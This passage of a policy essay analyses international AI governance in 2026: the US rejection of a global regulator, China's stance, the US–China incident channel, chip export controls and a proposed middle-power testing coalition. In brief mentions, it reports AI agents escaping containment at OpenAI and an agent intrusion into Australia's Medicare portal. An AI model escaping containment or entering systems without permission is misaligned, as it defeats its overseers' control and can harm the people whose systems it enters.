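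Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio briefed the Council's members. Altman said the industry "must not accept too much technological risk" just because the benefits seemed too great to slow down. Amodei promised by video that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. He also asked for common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents, Hürriyet Daily News reported. But Anthropic would decide for itself how much slowing down was necessary, and the Council has no way to hold Amodei to his promise.

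The UN Security Council meeting was a briefing, so the speeches did not lead to a vote. Britain, France and China each asked for stronger rules or cooperation. The United States opposed a global regulator, and any one permanent member can stop the Council from creating one.

### Why the United States refuses

President Trump had given his reasons the day before, in his speech to the General Assembly. He rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, said he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and said the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. He accepts some supervision by Americans, since he also said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. In Shenzhen in November he repeated his opposition to "globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US,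 China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The sovereignty argument is weaker than it seems, because the United States has agreed to outside checks when it valued what it got in return. It accepts international inspection at some civilian nuclear sites and belongs to the civil aviation organisation that audits its members. The strength of the innovation argument depends on how much a rule covers. Requiring a licence for every chatbot would slow a lot of useful work, while requiring tests of a few very large models before release would slow much less.

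Competition with China is the most serious reason for the United States to refuse international rules. If the United States obeyed a limit and China secretly broke it, the United States could lose its lead and gain no safety. But this is a reason to seek inspections that work, not to refuse to discuss them. And if the United States is ahead "by a lot", as Trump claims, a few weeks of testing would reduce its lead only slightly.

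Instead of international rules, the administration has the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, in which leading developers promised outside audits and minimum internal standards. A company that broke these promises would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which may matter a good deal while his officials decide which models foreigners may use. But the accord is domestic and creates no duty to any other government. The next administration could also drop it without Congress's approval.

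#### Would a global regulator know enough?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the Council another reason when he argued that nobody can effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), a Hungarian account of the meeting.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument of this kind in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economic planner needs is scattered among many people, often concerns particular times and places, and cannot be gathered in one office. Applied to AI, this suggests that a global regulator would know less about a model than the engineers who built it, and less about its uses than the hospitals and banks that rely on it. It would also impose one rule on everyone, so its mistakes would affect every country.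 If governments set their own rules instead, they could see which ones work and copy them.

This is a strong argument against a world body that decides which AI products people may have, but a weaker one against a body that sets a few conditions for very large projects. A few companies, rather than millions of people, hold most of the relevant knowledge about a frontier model, and a regulator with legal powers could require them to hand it over. Learning from fifty experiments also works only if the failures stay local and people can correct them, as they can with a bad labelling rule but not with an engineered pathogen that spreads across borders.

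Kratsios's version also proves too much, because ignorance about AI is a problem for American regulators and the companies themselves, and it makes it hard to know that the technology is "almost completely good". That ignorance is a reason for rules that governments can change quickly, and perhaps for rules that mostly produce information. An international duty to report incidents, for example, would help regulators learn what Kratsios says they do not yet know.

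### What China supports

China's official position is nearly the opposite of the American one. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI, and asks for a greater voice for developing countries. It opposes exclusive groups, and also "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology.

The Chinese government repeated much of this in November 2026, after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. China News Service reported that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to dividing countries by ideology or forming exclusive groups. Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that week that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Rediff's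 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

China is also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and it launched a year later. Its 29 signatories make up about 15% of the UN's membership. So far it is a place for governments to meet, with no known power to inspect or punish. It may appeal to developing countries that want technology and training more than safety rules. It is in some tension with China's support for the UN, because governments with few AI specialists now have another set of meetings to attend besides the UN's.

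China gives up little by supporting the UN. The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue cannot bind it, and it has a veto in the Security Council. Its opposition to coercive measures also serves its interests, since it cannot buy the best American chips. Letting foreign inspectors into its data centres or foreign testers examine its unreleased models would be a harder test of its support, but the 2023 initiative offers neither. China does regulate AI at home, with rules on algorithms and on labelling AI-generated content. If it accepted an international rule, it could probably apply the rule to its companies sooner than the United States could, since Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI.

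### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries also agreed to create a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

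The White House gave no start date for its planned AI incident channel with China. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that it also did not define which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would count under Triolo's trigger, but probably not under Chan's, because it did so little damage. Triolo's broader trigger would give earlier warnings but also many more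 false alarms.

Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise the channel would carry only what companies chose to tell their governments. Congress has not created a general duty to report such incidents, so the American side of the channel is weak even if both governments act in good faith.

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. On 10 November Bessent said that preparations had begun and that he expected the two sides to share AI testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News then reported that both governments had confirmed a session for 27 November. Accounts of the session are hard to find, so officials may have postponed it or met quietly. The two presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen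 on 19 November, but that cannot replace a working meeting of people who know how to test a model.

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and each can decide for itself which operations are "major". The promise may still hold better than its form suggests, because an army that let software start a war would endanger its own country too, an incentive that few rules on commercial AI provide.

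Because these talks are part of trade negotiations, AI safety gets a regular slot on the agenda and the attention of very senior officials, but a quarrel about soybeans or tariffs could delay a warning system. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

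### Levers outside the UN

Without the Council, governments have to rely on what they control themselves.

| Lever | Who holds it | Whom it could move | How the target could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Governments whose people and firms buy a lot of AI | Companies that earn a lot there | Sell a separate version, leave, or ask its own government to retaliate |
| Chip supply | Mainly the United States, with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | China, and countries without a chip industry | Make its own chips, rent computing power abroad, smuggle, or cut off minerals |
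| Fines and licences | Regulators where a company trains or sells its models | Companies, more than governments | Pay, appeal, leave or lobby |
| Public reporting | The UN Panel, testing institutes, researchers and journalists | Companies that need customers' trust, and elected governments | Refuse access, dispute the findings or ignore them |

#### Chips

The United States has the strongest means of enforcement, its control over exports of advanced chips, and is using it. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy was the H200, which required a licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department also acted against Chinese companies that rent better chips in other countries. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia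 and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

China can respond by developing its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try. He thinks they are probably many years behind, though he has an interest in presenting the controls as a success. China can also retaliate. It threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chip makers and arms manufacturers need these minerals, so each side can hurt the other.

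The chip controls do little to enforce safety rules, however. A sanction changes a government's behaviour only if complying would get it lifted. The American controls are meant to preserve a lead, and they would stay in place even if Chinese companies passed safety tests. Trump has suggested selling China the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the best, but that timing doesn't depend on how safely China uses them.

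The United States could use its chip export controls to improve safety by offering China chips in return for inspection. Chinese companies might, for example, get a fixed number of advanced chips in data centres where foreign inspectors could check how they were used. China would gain computing power, and the United States would learn far more about Chinese training runs than it can now. American officials who see America's lead as the best protection against Chinese AI would strongly oppose this deal. Chinese officials might also refuse, because they would still depend on a supplier that could cut them off. The offer also becomes less valuable every year as China's own chips improve.

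Also, neither the UN nor China acting alone can use this lever against the United States. American companies design the leading AI chips, and most of the factories and machines used to make them are in countries that rely on the United States for their defence.

#### Fines, licences and publicity

A regulator can fine a foreign company that has customers or property in its territory, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. The Commission's power to take a model off the market is a more serious threat than its fines. The Act's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3% of annual turnover for a large company, or about 11 days' worth. A developer that expected to beat a rival to market by a month by skipping a test might accept that fine.

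Licences are stronger than fines because the company has to wait for permission. But only the government of the country where a company trains its models can easily stop the training. If that government refuses the international rule, it is unlikely to enforce the rule through its own licences. A developer based in a small country could also move its next project elsewhere, although a data centre with 100,000 chips is slow to move.

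Publicity costs little and needs nobody's consent when a model is open or an incident is already known. It can drive away a company's customers and embarrass an elected government, but it is weak against a determined major power. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member uses its veto, so that the member faces questions about its reasons. Russia still vetoed the North Korea panel in 2024. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and another critical report from the UN is unlikely to change his mind. It might reach American voters and members of Congress, who have more influence over him than the UN.

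### Could the middle powers act together?

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have proposed the most promising way to enforce rules without the consent of the American or Chinese government, which is to put pressure on AI companies. According to PYMNTS's summary of their commentary, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union would combine their markets and require any company selling AI there to accept testing before deployment and independent audits.

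The threat of exclusion from the coalition's markets would work if a developer stood to lose more profit from exclusion than it would spend on complying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer makes a profit of $10 billion a year, $3 billion of it in the coalition's countries, and that tests and audits would cost it $1 billion a year in delays and staff. It would accept them, because exclusion would cost three times as much. If countries accounting for $2 billion of that profit left the coalition, exclusion would cost only $1 billion, and the developer would have no clear reason to comply.

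The coalition also has to be willing to carry out its threat. If people and firms in its countries gain $20 billion a year from the developer's models, excluding the developer would hurt them far more than it would hurt the company. The company would know this and might wait for the coalition to give in. But if those users could switch to other models and lose only $1 billion, the threat would be much easier to believe.

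Enforcement therefore depends on whether the coalition has good substitutes for the models it excludes. It does if at least one leading developer accepts the tests. The coalition can then exclude the others one at a time, and each company will fear losing customers to a rival. Several developers have asked for outside testing, so it is quite possible that one would accept. The coalition has no good substitute if all the American companies refuse together, or if their government forbids them to comply. Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada could replace some of the lost models, but probably not the most capable ones.

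Chinese models would be of limited help to the coalition. Many are free to download, which protects users from being cut off, but their developers earn little from the coalition's users and so have little to lose from exclusion. A government could keep an untested model out of hospitals and ministries, but not off private computers. The coalition would also look foolish if it rejected an American model for skipping a test and then adopted an untested Chinese one.

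Washington could respond by restricting the coalition's access to American AI or by threatening tariffs. Foreign customers know how quickly they can lose access, because the June export order cut them off from two Anthropic models. Brazil, one of the countries LaForge and Orr want to include, is also on the list for the new chip licences. American companies are exempt from that rule, so the easiest way for Brazil to get advanced chips may be to host an American company's data centre. That would make it more dependent on the country whose companies it was trying to regulate. The administration could also threaten tariffs, perhaps against one member at a time, and a government with a large export industry might leave the coalition rather than risk them.

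The middle powers could retaliate by withholding chip supplies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory those chips need. American developers could not expand for long without either. But stopping these exports would cost the Netherlands and South Korea a great deal of money, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some legal control over their sale. South Korea also relies on American troops. The threat of withholding these supplies could help deter the United States from cutting off a coalition, but the supplies are too valuable to withhold every time a company fails an audit.

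The coalition's condition would be stronger if it applied to developers and not only to the models sold in its countries. If the coalition requires tests only for those models, a developer can release a new model in the United States immediately and sell it to the coalition months later. The coalition's own customers would have to wait, and the developer could carry on as before in the United States. Under a condition on developers, a company that wanted to sell anything in the coalition's countries would have to let auditors check how it contains its agents during training and testing, wherever that happened. This would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026. It would also provoke the US government more, because foreign auditors would be working inside American laboratories.

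The middle powers could start with public contracts. Governments buy a lot of software, and they can refuse to buy from a company that has not passed an audit. They would not have to ban anything or police private customers. Ministries that depend on a model could have a few years to find a replacement. LaForge and Orr also suggest sharing technical testing facilities, which the coalition would need before it could demand tests from anyone. They see the Geneva summit in June 2027 as the moment to agree on an agenda. A joint purchasing rule with a date and a named testing institute would be a realistic request there.
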